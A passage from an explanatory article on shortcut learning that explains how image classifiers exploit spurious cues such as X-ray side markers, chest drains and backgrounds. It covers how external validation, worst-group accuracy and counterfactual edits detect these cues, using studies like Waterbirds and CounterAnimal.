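A drop like this could have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. Simpler models, which might be less prone to learning irrelevant details, had the same drop. The meaning of the label could also have changed. X-rays in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish patients counted as positive based on a laboratory test, even if their lungs looked normal. When the researchers counted only the Spanish X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the drop remained.

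Saliency maps were used to colour each part of an X-ray by its influence on the networks' predictions. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The style of the side markers differed between the collections, and only the X-rays from papers and websites had arrows.

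They also trained generative networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but the networks had also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably put the altered X-rays in the opposite class. This shows that the alterations included most of what the classifiers used, but it doesn't show how much each alteration mattered, because the networks made them all at once.

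Editing one feature at a time gave clearer evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the healthy patient and fell to about 1/280 of their original value for the sick patient. When they instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, none lowered the sick patient's odds as much, and only four raised the healthy patient's odds more. In another X-ray without COVID-19, they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where they usually appear in the COVID-19 images. This raised the odds about 700-fold, and only four of 1,000 random patches raised them more.

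### What the surviving performance may rest on

Testing on the other dataset revealed a serious problem, so external validation has worked so far. But the networks kept half of their performance there, and DeGrave and colleagues found that some of that half may also come from shortcuts. A developer who took it as evidence that the networks had learned something about the disease could therefore be mistaken.

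Networks trained on one dataset to recognise a patient's sex and the projection (whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from the front or the back) also worked on X-rays from the other dataset. The difference in shoulder position between patients with and without COVID-19 also appeared in both datasets. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore use any of these cues in either dataset.

The evidence is strongest for positioning, because moving the shoulders changed the classifier's output. For sex and projection, the experiments show only that a network can detect them. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) argues that a model must encode a feature to use it as a shortcut, but that encoding the feature does not prove the model uses it. DeGrave and colleagues did not measure how much each cue contributed to external performance. They conclude that only a minority of the total performance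 reflects real signs of COVID-19, which assumes that shortcuts account for all of the half lost in external testing and at least some of the rest. That is plausible after their checks, but some of the loss could also come from real signs of disease that look different on other scanners.

A shared cue can contribute more when it is more unevenly distributed between patients with and without the disease. If 60% of COVID-19 patients and 50% of other patients were men, a model that used only the patient's sex would have an AUC of 0.55, by the same formula as in the radiotherapy example. If staff took 70% of the COVID-19 X-rays but only 30% of the others from the front, a model that used only the projection would have an AUC of 0.70.

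Data from real patients suggest that such cues can predict disease quite well. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) gave a simple statistical model only the year of birth, sex and X-ray projection for patients in PadChest. Its AUC was 0.60 for pneumonia, between 0.70 and 0.72 for three other conditions, and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. An image classifier with an external AUC of 0.7 may therefore have learned little more than the patient's age and sex and how staff took the X-ray.

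DeGrave and Janizek advised that every institution in a study should supply both positive and negative cases, as Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports. Researchers still use collections that don't meet this condition, such as the set of brain scans that *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* used in 2026, in which almost all the images without a tumour came from one source.

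### Chest drains

Unlike the side markers, which were an accident of how researchers assembled the data, chest drains accompany collapsed lungs in any hospital that treats the condition. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from CheXpert, a large American collection, and tested them on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. Each test used 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 300 with neither a collapsed lung nor a drain. The researchers varied how many of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain.

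| Patients with a collapsed lung who have a drain | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

These figures are averages for networks trained on 24,000 images. In the new collection, the AUC fell by about 0.04 when every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and by 0.11 when none did. Suppose a developer had measured an AUC of 0.810 on the mixed CheXpert test, and all the external patients with a collapsed lung had drains. The developer would have seen an external AUC of 0.811 and concluded that performance had not dropped. But patients without a drain need the diagnosis most, because doctors have usually already found the collapsed lung in patients who have one.

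The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of drains, because doctors tend to use them for larger collapses, which are also easier to see. A network that ignored drains might therefore show some of the same gap. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-world Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that also found a gap. In that study, a network trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUC of 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

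Patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung provide a more direct test, because a network that uses drains should raise false alarms on them. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent built a detector for collapsed lungs after a clinician asked that drains not mislead it. At first, 40% of the false alarms were on images with drains, compared with the 16% expected if drains played no role. After the agent revised the model, the share fell to 19%. The AUC for patients without drains rose in every group that the researchers tested. The improvement began with a clinician who knew that drains could mislead the model, and a good external score would not have given anyone a reason to check for this.

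### Hip fractures and tumour markers

If hospitals share a cue, a tester can compare patients within one hospital who are alike on that cue. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, using 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York health system, 3% of which showed a fracture. From the X-rays alone, their models could identify the scanner model almost perfectly and tell fairly well whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (an AUC of 0.79). Such details of hospital routine also helped predict fractures. A model that used only details of this kind predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model.

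Badgeley and colleagues then retested the image model on smaller sets of patients. They kept all 207 test X-rays with a fracture and chose about as many without one.

- With random controls, the AUC was 0.77.
- With controls of similar age and sex, it was 0.76.
- With controls who were also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls, it was 0.67.
- With controls who were similar in hospital routine as well, including scanner and order priority, it was 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

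A tester who had stopped at the result for age and sex would have wrongly cleared the model. The final result is good evidence that the model detected fractures mainly through the circumstances of the X-ray. It doesn't show which circumstances mattered most or how the model would have done in another city. A model that recognised particular scanners would probably fail there. But doctors everywhere are more likely to mark an order as urgent when they suspect a fracture, so a model that recognised urgent orders could pass.

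This model was fairly weak, trained on shrunken images with only 572 examples of fractures. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a stronger model by Gale and colleagues, its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. That model first zoomed in on the hip joint, which removed much of the irrelevant detail, and it was trained on many more fractures. However, its patients' records were less complete, so the matching covered fewer variables.

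Badgeley and colleagues also explain why this kind of reliance matters even if accuracy holds up. A radiologist who knows that a patient has just fallen may treat the model's score as separate evidence, even though the score already reflects signs of the fall in the image, and so count the same fact twice. In a simulation, combining the image score with the patient's details as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that took the overlap into account. The loss is small, but no test of the image model alone would show it.

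Some cues come from the tumours themselves, and hospitals have even less influence over these. Some models predict from ordinary microscope slides whether a tumour carries a particular mutation, which can affect the choice of drug. Muhammad Dawood and colleagues studied such models on more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, bowel, lung and womb cancers, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026). Mutations in a gene called *BRAF*, for example, often occur together with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model can learn to recognise the combination and report it as a *BRAF* mutation. The models' accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at tumours with this instability, or only at high-grade breast cancers.

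This link between the two markers comes from the biology of the tumours, so slides from another hospital will probably show it too. A model that relies on it would pass external validation and still give wrong answers for patients who have one marker without the other. Dawood and colleagues also compared the models with a much simpler predictor, the tumour grade that pathologists already assign. On some tasks, the models were right just over 80% of the time and the grade alone about 75%. This comparison shows how little some of the models add, but external validation does not usually include it.

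### When external validation does catch the cue

In other studies, most of what a model had wrongly learned stopped working in the new data. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on PadChest X-rays with parts of the image blacked out. Even when a black rectangle covered the lungs, the networks detected all five conditions in the study, with AUCs of at least 0.74. A radiology resident found only 2 of 35 cases in images with the lungs hidden. A network trained on full X-rays did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they hid everything else.

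Sourget and colleagues then tested the networks on 22,004 full X-rays from ChestX-ray14. The AUCs of the networks trained without lungs in the images fell to between 0.51 and 0.63, with most close to 0.5. The features they had relied on in the Valencia data were mostly useless in the American data. Part of this drop may have occurred simply because the networks were trained on blacked-out images and tested on complete ones.

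The same test also shows why a low external score is hard to interpret. Networks trained only on the lungs, which seems the safest way to avoid irrelevant cues, had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.60 on the new data. For most conditions, the networks trained on full images did best, with AUCs of up to 0.72. Someone choosing by external score would pick the full-image networks, even though in PadChest they had done better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs.

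In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) trained networks on X-rays whose pixels they had put in random order, which removes the anatomy and leaves only the overall mix of light and dark. A network trained on unshuffled X-rays from MIMIC-CXR had an AUC of 0.85 on held-out images from that collection and 0.73 on CheXpert. A network trained on shuffled MIMIC-CXR images had an AUC of 0.63 on shuffled images from MIMIC-CXR but 0.50, no better than chance, on shuffled images from CheXpert. The mix of light and dark therefore predicted disease in MIMIC-CXR but not in CheXpert, probably because it depends on the scanner and its settings.

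Ong Ly and colleagues use these figures to estimate a model's external AUC without any external data:

estimated external AUC = AUC on normal images − AUC on shuffled images + 0.5

For MIMIC-CXR, the formula gives 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72, close to the actual 0.73. Across 13 datasets, which also included heart recordings, lung sounds and clinical notes, the usual internal score overestimated the external AUC by 0.20 on average, while the formula underestimated it by 0.04. The formula did worse on one set of heart recordings, where it predicted 0.52 instead of the actual 0.70.

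The formula treats everything that shuffling destroys as reliable medical evidence. Shuffling destroys both the lungs and the drains in an image, so a network that recognises drains would lose that ability on shuffled images, and the formula would count its success with drains as real skill. The estimate might well be accurate, because drains also work as a cue in the next hospital.

### Cues that stay in one hospital and cues found in all of them

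The cues in these studies have different links to the diagnosis, and only some of those links are likely to hold in another hospital.

| Cue | What links it to the diagnosis | Is the link likely in another hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| Style of side markers, drawn arrows | Researchers took sick and healthy patients from different collections | No, unless someone assembled the new data in the same way |
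| Brightness and contrast | Wards see different patients and use different scanners | Usually not |
| Projection and posture | Staff X-ray very ill patients differently | Yes |
| Chest drain | Doctors use it to treat the condition | Yes |
| Urgent order | A doctor already suspects the condition | Probably |
| Age and sex | The disease is more common in some groups | Often |
| Microsatellite instability, for *BRAF* | The two occur together in tumours | Yes |

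Links between a cue and a diagnosis tend to hold at a new hospital if they come from the disease, the patients or standard medical care, but tend to break if they come from one hospital's equipment or the way researchers gathered the data. A portable X-ray machine can provide both kinds of cue. A model that relies on the machine's brand will fail in a hospital that uses another brand, but a model that relies on whether the X-ray is portable will probably succeed, since most hospitals use portable X-rays for patients who are too ill to move.

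Some recent medical papers acknowledge this limit of external validation. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for a study of prostate biopsies, notes that sites and scanners differ in how many severe cancers they handle, and that results will be too optimistic if the validation data share this bias. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (2026) gives a similar warning about confounding shared by the development and validation data. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue more generally that testing reliability means comparing a model's predictions with outcomes, so even a perfect record cannot show that the way the model makes predictions reflects how the disease produces those outcomes.

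According to *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), researchers following TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for studies of prediction models, should describe their evaluation data, accuracy measures, calibration, decision thresholds and uncertainty. A paper on the collapsed-lung networks could report all of these for a second hospital without mentioning how many patients had chest drains.

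The review *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Bertolaccini, Chiari and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the testing these cases need. Bertolaccini and colleagues want external validation to cover each laboratory and scanner, and they want researchers to show that a measurement taken from a slide adds information beyond the cancer's stage, its known markers and basic image quality. The second requirement could expose a model that merely detects microsatellite instability, while a test at another hospital probably would not.

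Testers can also choose data in which the medical practice that produces a cue is different, and they may not need another hospital to find it. X-rays taken before anyone inserted a drain would test the collapsed-lung networks better than X-rays of a thousand treated patients from abroad. For cues such as sex, testers can change the mix of patients. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained models to detect fluid around the lungs on CheXpert images in which the condition was correlated with one sex, then tested them on images with the correlation reversed. A model that relies on the patient's sex will do badly on this test, even though all the images come from one collection, but it could pass at any hospital where the original correlation holds.

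## Tests scored by group

Müller and Berens tested for reliance on a patient's sex by reversing its link to the disease. Testers who know which cue to look for can often detect reliance on it without changing the mix of cases. They group the test cases by correct answer and cue, measure the model's accuracy on each group, and judge the model by the lowest score, called the worst-group accuracy. In the cows and camels example, the four groups are cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand.

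In the training country of the worked example, where the ground matched the label 90% of the time, the ground classifier scored 90% and the shape classifier 80%. Ranking them by worst-group accuracy reverses the order. The ground classifier gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong, so it scores 0%. The shape classifier scores 80%, because it is right 80% of the time in all four groups.

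This works even though the link between ground and label is as strong as ever. A model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracies on the groups:

accuracy = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *π*<sub>*g*</sub> · acc<sub>*g*</sub>

Here *π*<sub>*g*</sub> is the share of test cases in group *g*. A stronger or weaker link between ground and label changes these shares but not the accuracy within each group, provided the pictures in the group stay equally hard. Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on the shares, so the tester only needs enough pictures of cows on sand to measure the model's accuracy on them. If the data contain none, the tester can't measure that accuracy.

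### Waterbirds

The best-known dataset for this kind of test is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Each picture shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a background of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds had a water background and 95% of the landbirds had a land background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The percentages imply roughly 180 landbirds on water, 1,060 waterbirds on water and 3,500 landbirds on land.

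A network with standard training classified 97.3% of the test birds correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, where waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the pictures. Getting 40% of them wrong would lower the average by only half a point.

Sagawa and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere. A network that classified celebrities in photographs as blond or dark-haired was right 94.8% of the time on average but 41.1% in its worst group. Blond men were rare in its training data. A language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it was right 82.5% of the time on average but 65.7% in its worst group. In that dataset, words such as "never" were a cue for contradiction.

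Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which was also tested, trains a model to minimise its error on the group where it does worst instead of its average error. It needs group labels for the training data. The Waterbirds results show that average error is a poor guide to error on the worst group.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
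| Standard, until the network fits every training picture | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Standard, stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped after one pass | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The two networks whose training stopped after one pass differ by less than a point on average but by 79 points in the worst group. Ordinary training settings can matter too. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that taking larger steps during training made networks less vulnerable to spurious cues.

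The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest, because Waterbirds is no longer much of a challenge for methods that can target the background. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, list a worst-group accuracy of 91.8% for a method that retrains only a network's last layer, on data with balanced groups. They also tested a large version of CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI. It scored 83.6% in its worst group, and 96.0% when they cut out the bird and put it on a plain grey background. The 96.0% is somewhat inflated, because they used the correct label to pick out which object was the bird. Without the label, the score was 86.8%. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reported that training on pictures with swapped backgrounds beat every method in the comparison that uses group labels. The swaps came from a ready-made set of edits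 that suited the dataset.

The full set of group scores can be more informative than the lowest score alone. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports all four group scores for an earlier test of CLIP.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

When the background changes from water to land, CLIP's accuracy falls by 18 points on waterbirds and rises by 9 points on landbirds. This suggests that CLIP is more likely to answer "landbird" when the background is land and "waterbird" when it is water. If land backgrounds only made birds harder to see, accuracy should fall for both groups.

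### The cue must be known and labelled

Grouping pictures only by ground reveals little about whether a classifier relies on fences. The classifier that takes a majority vote of shape, ground and fence has a worst-group accuracy of 72% when pictures are grouped by ground alone, and 0% when they are grouped by both ground and fence. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the general point that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids particular known shortcuts. They don't establish that it uses the intended evidence.

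Poorly chosen groups can hide a model's reliance on a cue even when the tester knows about the cue. Zhou and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to the cows. Suppose two photo collections are the same size, and each has as much grass as sand. In the first, every animal on grass is a cow, and the animals on sand are half cows and half camels. In the second, every animal on sand is a camel, and the animals on grass are half cows and half camels. If the tester treats each collection as a group, the ground classifier scores 75% on both, which doesn't reveal the problem. If the tester instead groups the same photos by animal and ground, the classifier scores 0% on cows on sand.

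Zhou and colleagues use the example to explain why group DRO can fail. Giving the second collection more weight increases the share of camels on grass, which weakens the link between grass and cows. But it also increases the share of camels on sand, which strengthens the link between sand and camels. The ground matches the label in 75% of the data no matter how the training procedure weights the two collections.

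Imperfect group labels can still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the hair-colour experiment without labels for sex, using labels for lipstick and four other attributes instead. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the right labels and 37.8% for standard training. This worked because lipstick is closely related to sex, the real cue. A tester who doesn't know the cue could choose such a substitute only by luck.

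Researchers have tried to find the groups automatically. One method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), makes a heatmap of the regions in each image that influenced the model's answer, then clusters the heatmaps. If one cluster highlights horses and another highlights a copyright tag in the corner, the model has probably learned two ways to recognise a horse. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested SpRAy with little data, a very strong cue and very few images in which the cue pointed to the wrong answer. The method performed poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. A model is especially likely to learn the cue under these conditions.

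### Small groups give noisy scores

The most informative groups are often the smallest. If a model gets 40 out of 50 cases right, its measured accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either side would take nearly 700 cases.

Taking the lowest of several noisy scores biases the result downward. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group, and each group has 50 test cases. With four groups, the lowest score will average about 74%. With 16 groups, the number in CivilComments, it will average about 70%. A model that is equally accurate on every group can therefore appear to have a weak spot, and its lowest score tends to fall as the tester checks more groups.

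Sagawa and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, which they could do only because they were making the pictures themselves. For the language task, they moved examples out of the training set to enlarge the rare groups in the test set. They warn that choosing a model's settings by worst-group accuracy would be noisier if the validation data were as lopsided as the training data, as they usually are.

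Delzer and Bender compared five methods for correcting a model that relies on a spurious cue. They deliberately left the validation data unbalanced, with so few examples from the rare groups that choosing settings became unreliable. They tried the four methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining, which don't. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images to the training data. It was also the only one that needed no group labels, though a tester would still need labelled groups to check that it had worked.

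### Fixing one cue at a time

Correcting one weakness can make a model perform worse on another group. Alavi reports that Li and colleagues found this "Whac-a-Mole" effect in 2023: when they reduced a model's use of one shortcut, it relied more on another. The effect can appear, for example, on UrbanCars, a dataset where both the background and a second object in the picture are cues to the type of car.

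Alavi worked out when this happens in a simple linear model. Each feature has a strength *s* = ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)), where *r* is how often the feature matches the label in training. If the intended evidence is clear, the model classifies a group correctly when

*s*<sub>intended</sub> + Σ *s*<sub>helpful cues</sub> − Σ *s*<sub>misleading cues</sub> > 0

A picture might show a clearly visible cow standing on sand in front of a fence. At the earlier match rates, the shape favors "cow" with a strength of 1.39, the fence favors "cow" with 2.20, and the ground favors "camel" with 2.20. The fence cancels the ground, leaving a total of 1.39, so the model correctly answers "cow". If developers then train the model to ignore fences, the total falls to −0.81 and the model answers "camel". The ground's weight hasn't changed, but it now determines the answer in more pictures because the fence no longer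 cancels it.

The worst group overall is cows on sand with no fence. Their total rises from −3.01 to −0.81, so the model still gets them wrong, but by less. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a cue never lowers the worst score over all combinations of cues, even when it lowers the scores of particular groups. A tester who scores only one cue at a time could therefore think that a correction has made the model worse when it has helped. Experiments with deep networks on artificial and real images showed the same pattern.

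Developers often remove a cue by training on edited pictures, for example with the background replaced, and use another program to check that the edits haven't altered the animal. Alavi also calculated how many bad edits the training can tolerate. Suppose the intended evidence matches the label with probability *p* and one cue, with match rate *r*, remains uncorrected. Then the share of bad edits must stay below

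*δ*\* = (*p* − *r*) / (2*p* − 1)

With *p* = 0.95, up to about 17% of the edits can be bad if *r* = 0.8, but under 6% if *r* = 0.9. In an extreme case, where the remaining cue matched the label in every training example, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. One genuine example in which the cue misleads would prevent the model from completely ignoring the intended evidence. When software generated all the edits, the full method beat standard training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than it did with exact edits.

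### CounterAnimal and the choice of cue

A cue that researchers found by studying one model may be the wrong one to test in another, even if the cue is well known and carefully labelled. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, compared it with models trained on ImageNet. The gap between accuracy on the original ImageNet pictures and on several shifted versions was up to 75% smaller for CLIP. The paper suggests this is because a model not trained on ImageNet shouldn't be able to exploit correlations found only there.

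That is a good reason to expect CLIP to avoid ImageNet's cues, but CLIP could have learned other cues from its own training data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that researchers designed the usual tests mainly around ImageNet models. They built a new test, CounterAnimal, around CLIP.

The researchers collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a CLIP model on the remaining photographs. If the model's accuracy for an animal varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds, they put the photographs with its best background in an "easy" group and those with its worst in a "hard" group. The final test covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The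 model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the procedure using an ImageNet model, a ResNet-50, to choose the groups. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy drops from easy to hard photographs on both tests. The codes stand for network designs, and ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 each appear in a CLIP version and an ImageNet version.

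| Model | Drop on the test built with CLIP | Drop on the test built with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to build the CLIP test) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, from OpenAI | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (used to build the other test) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

On the test built with CLIP, the ImageNet version of each design has a much smaller drop than the CLIP version. On the test built with ResNet-50, the ImageNet models' drops are 7 to 12 points larger than on the CLIP test, and their advantage over CLIP shrinks or disappears. Either test alone would give a misleading comparison of how much the two families rely on backgrounds.

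The table doesn't show a complete reversal, because on the test built with ResNet-50, the CLIP version of ViT-B/16 still has a slightly larger drop than the ImageNet version. The 30-point drop is also inflated. The photographs were sorted into easy and hard using the same model's scores, so some of the difference is chance. When Wang and colleagues reworded the captions that the model compares with each picture, its drop fell to 23.5 points. The drops of the other CLIP models are better evidence, since their scores weren't used to choose the groups.

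Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered data had smaller drops on CounterAnimal, but adding more training data didn't reliably help. The best CLIP model lost only 6.6 points, less than any of the ImageNet models.

If CLIP learned these cues from its training data, the easy backgrounds should be more common there. Wang and colleagues searched a large public collection of captioned web images, of the kind used to train many CLIP models, and counted how often each background appeared among the closest matches for each animal. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. Some of the counts are very small, such as one flamingo on water and none in the sky, but the pattern supports their explanation.

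CLIP has other weaknesses besides backgrounds. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resisted spurious visual cues better than simple linear classifiers did, but was much worse at handling writing in the picture and ambiguous category names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. A tester who took their list of cues from image classifiers without a language component might not think to test for either problem.

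### Misleading backgrounds or harder photographs

The polar bears on grass may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as being further away, dirtier or in unusual poses. The animals in CounterAnimal were photographed against their backgrounds, not pasted onto them like the birds in Waterbirds, so a low score in the hard group could reflect either the model's reliance on backgrounds or these other difficulties.

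Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by cutting out each animal and placing it on a grey background. The gap between easy and hard photographs for a large CLIP model fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. If CLIP's use of the background were the whole explanation, the gap should have almost disappeared. They conclude that the hard photographs are harder by perhaps 8 to 10 points for reasons other than the background. They also tried a version of CLIP that takes the animal's outline as an extra input, and its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. But this version still receives the background, so the result is weaker evidence of how much the background matters.

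Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, put the background's contribution much lower. They divided each picture into regions, blocked one region at a time inside the network, and measured how much this weakened the match between the picture and the model's answer. The CLIP model they studied misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The paper puts background errors at only 6.23% in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. If these are shares of the errors, as the paper's other figures suggest, background errors affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which would explain only about a tenth of the gap in error rates between the groups.

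This estimate is probably too low, because the method attributes each error to either the animal or the background, and a model can use both. A model might look mostly at the spots on a jaguar and still choose "cheetah" because of the grass behind it. In the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues used an image generator to put objects from 33 categories on 20 kinds of background, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points. Some of that fall may come from flaws in the generated pictures, but a fall that large would be unlikely if CLIP barely used backgrounds. They also found correct answers that relied on the background, which a count of errors would miss. For example, CLIP recognised a water ouzel by the surrounding water.

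CounterAnimal therefore exaggerates how much CLIP relies on backgrounds, but the gap shrinks when they are removed, which suggests that the reliance is real. Testers can avoid the ambiguity by using the same objects in both groups. This is easier with sound than with photographs because one recording can be played over another. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixes sounds such as coughing with unrelated background noise such as a vacuum cleaner. Two annotators helped reduce 50,116 mixtures to the final 16,378, rejecting those in which, for example, the background drowned out the main sound.

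Abu Ayoub and colleagues tested methods that learn to recognise a new sound from only one or five examples. In some tasks, each sound had the same kinds of background in the examples and in the test clips. In others, the backgrounds changed, and noise that had accompanied one sound could accompany another. Both kinds of task used the same main sounds, so the difference in accuracy couldn't come from harder sounds. Many methods became much less accurate when the backgrounds changed, including some built on large pretrained audio models. Methods that were similarly accurate when the backgrounds stayed the same could lose very different amounts of accuracy when they changed. To check that the noise was mainly responsible, the researchers tested the methods again on the main sounds alone.

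## Tests that change one feature at a time

Testers can also change one feature of an input, such as the ground under a cow, and check whether the model's answer changes. The original and edited inputs form a counterfactual pair. A model's flip rate is the share of pairs on which its answer changes.

Testers can make two kinds of edits. A cue swap changes the cue but keeps the intended evidence, such as by putting the same cow on different ground. The answer should stay the same, so the flip rate should be 0%. An evidence swap changes the intended evidence but keeps the cue, such as by replacing the cow with a camel on the same grass. The answer should change, so the flip rate should be 100%.

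A classifier can pass the cue swap and fail the evidence swap. Suppose every animal is easy to see, and every cow in the test photographs has a fence behind it that remains when the tester edits something else. The table gives the flip rates of three classifiers that each use one feature.

| Classifier uses | Flip rate when the ground changes (should be 0%) | Flip rate when the animal changes (should be 100%) |
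|---|---|---|
| Shape of the animal | 0% | 100% |
| Ground | 100% | 0% |
| Fence | 0% | 0% |

A tester who changed only the ground would wrongly conclude that the fence classifier uses the right evidence. Changing the animal would show that the classifier's answer depends on something else, but the tester would still have to find out what.

### Flip rates and accuracy

The earlier classifier that takes a majority vote of shape, ground and fence had an accuracy of 0.72 + 0.26*q*, where *q* is the share of photographs in which the ground matches the label. Changing the ground changes the vote only when the shape and the fence disagree, which happens in 26% of photographs (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26). This flip rate is the same as the coefficient of *q*. It would still be 26% in a country where grass predicts cows as well as it did in training, even though the accuracy wouldn't change there.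 An edit can therefore measure one model's reliance on a cue without a second country or a second model.

But the flip rate doesn't measure *q*. This classifier's flip rate stays the same when *q* is low, even though its accuracy is much lower. To find out how often the ground will mislead the classifier, someone has to look at photographs from the place where people will use it.

### Swapped backgrounds

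Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The objects belonged to nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. In one test set, each new background came from a different photograph of the same class, and in a second it came from a photograph of a random class. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of the objects on same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those on random-class backgrounds.

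Most of the drop therefore came before the background's class changed. Rough edges, leftover traces of the old scene and the loss of the exact original setting may all have contributed. A tester who compared the originals with the random backgrounds would have measured a 20-point drop, but the background's class accounted for only 6 of those points. The drop due to the background's class ranged from 6 to 14 points across networks trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points across networks trained only on the nine classes.

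Two other results from the same paper sound more alarming. In a worst-case test, the researchers searched for the most misleading backgrounds and, for 87.5% of the objects, found one that made a network name the background's class. They also concluded that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of images. They counted images that the network classified correctly in their original form but incorrectly once the object was pasted onto a random background, so the pasting itself may have caused some of these failures.

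Newer networks still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including CLIP, on objects pasted onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. They measured how related two categories were by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use to recognise them. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related.

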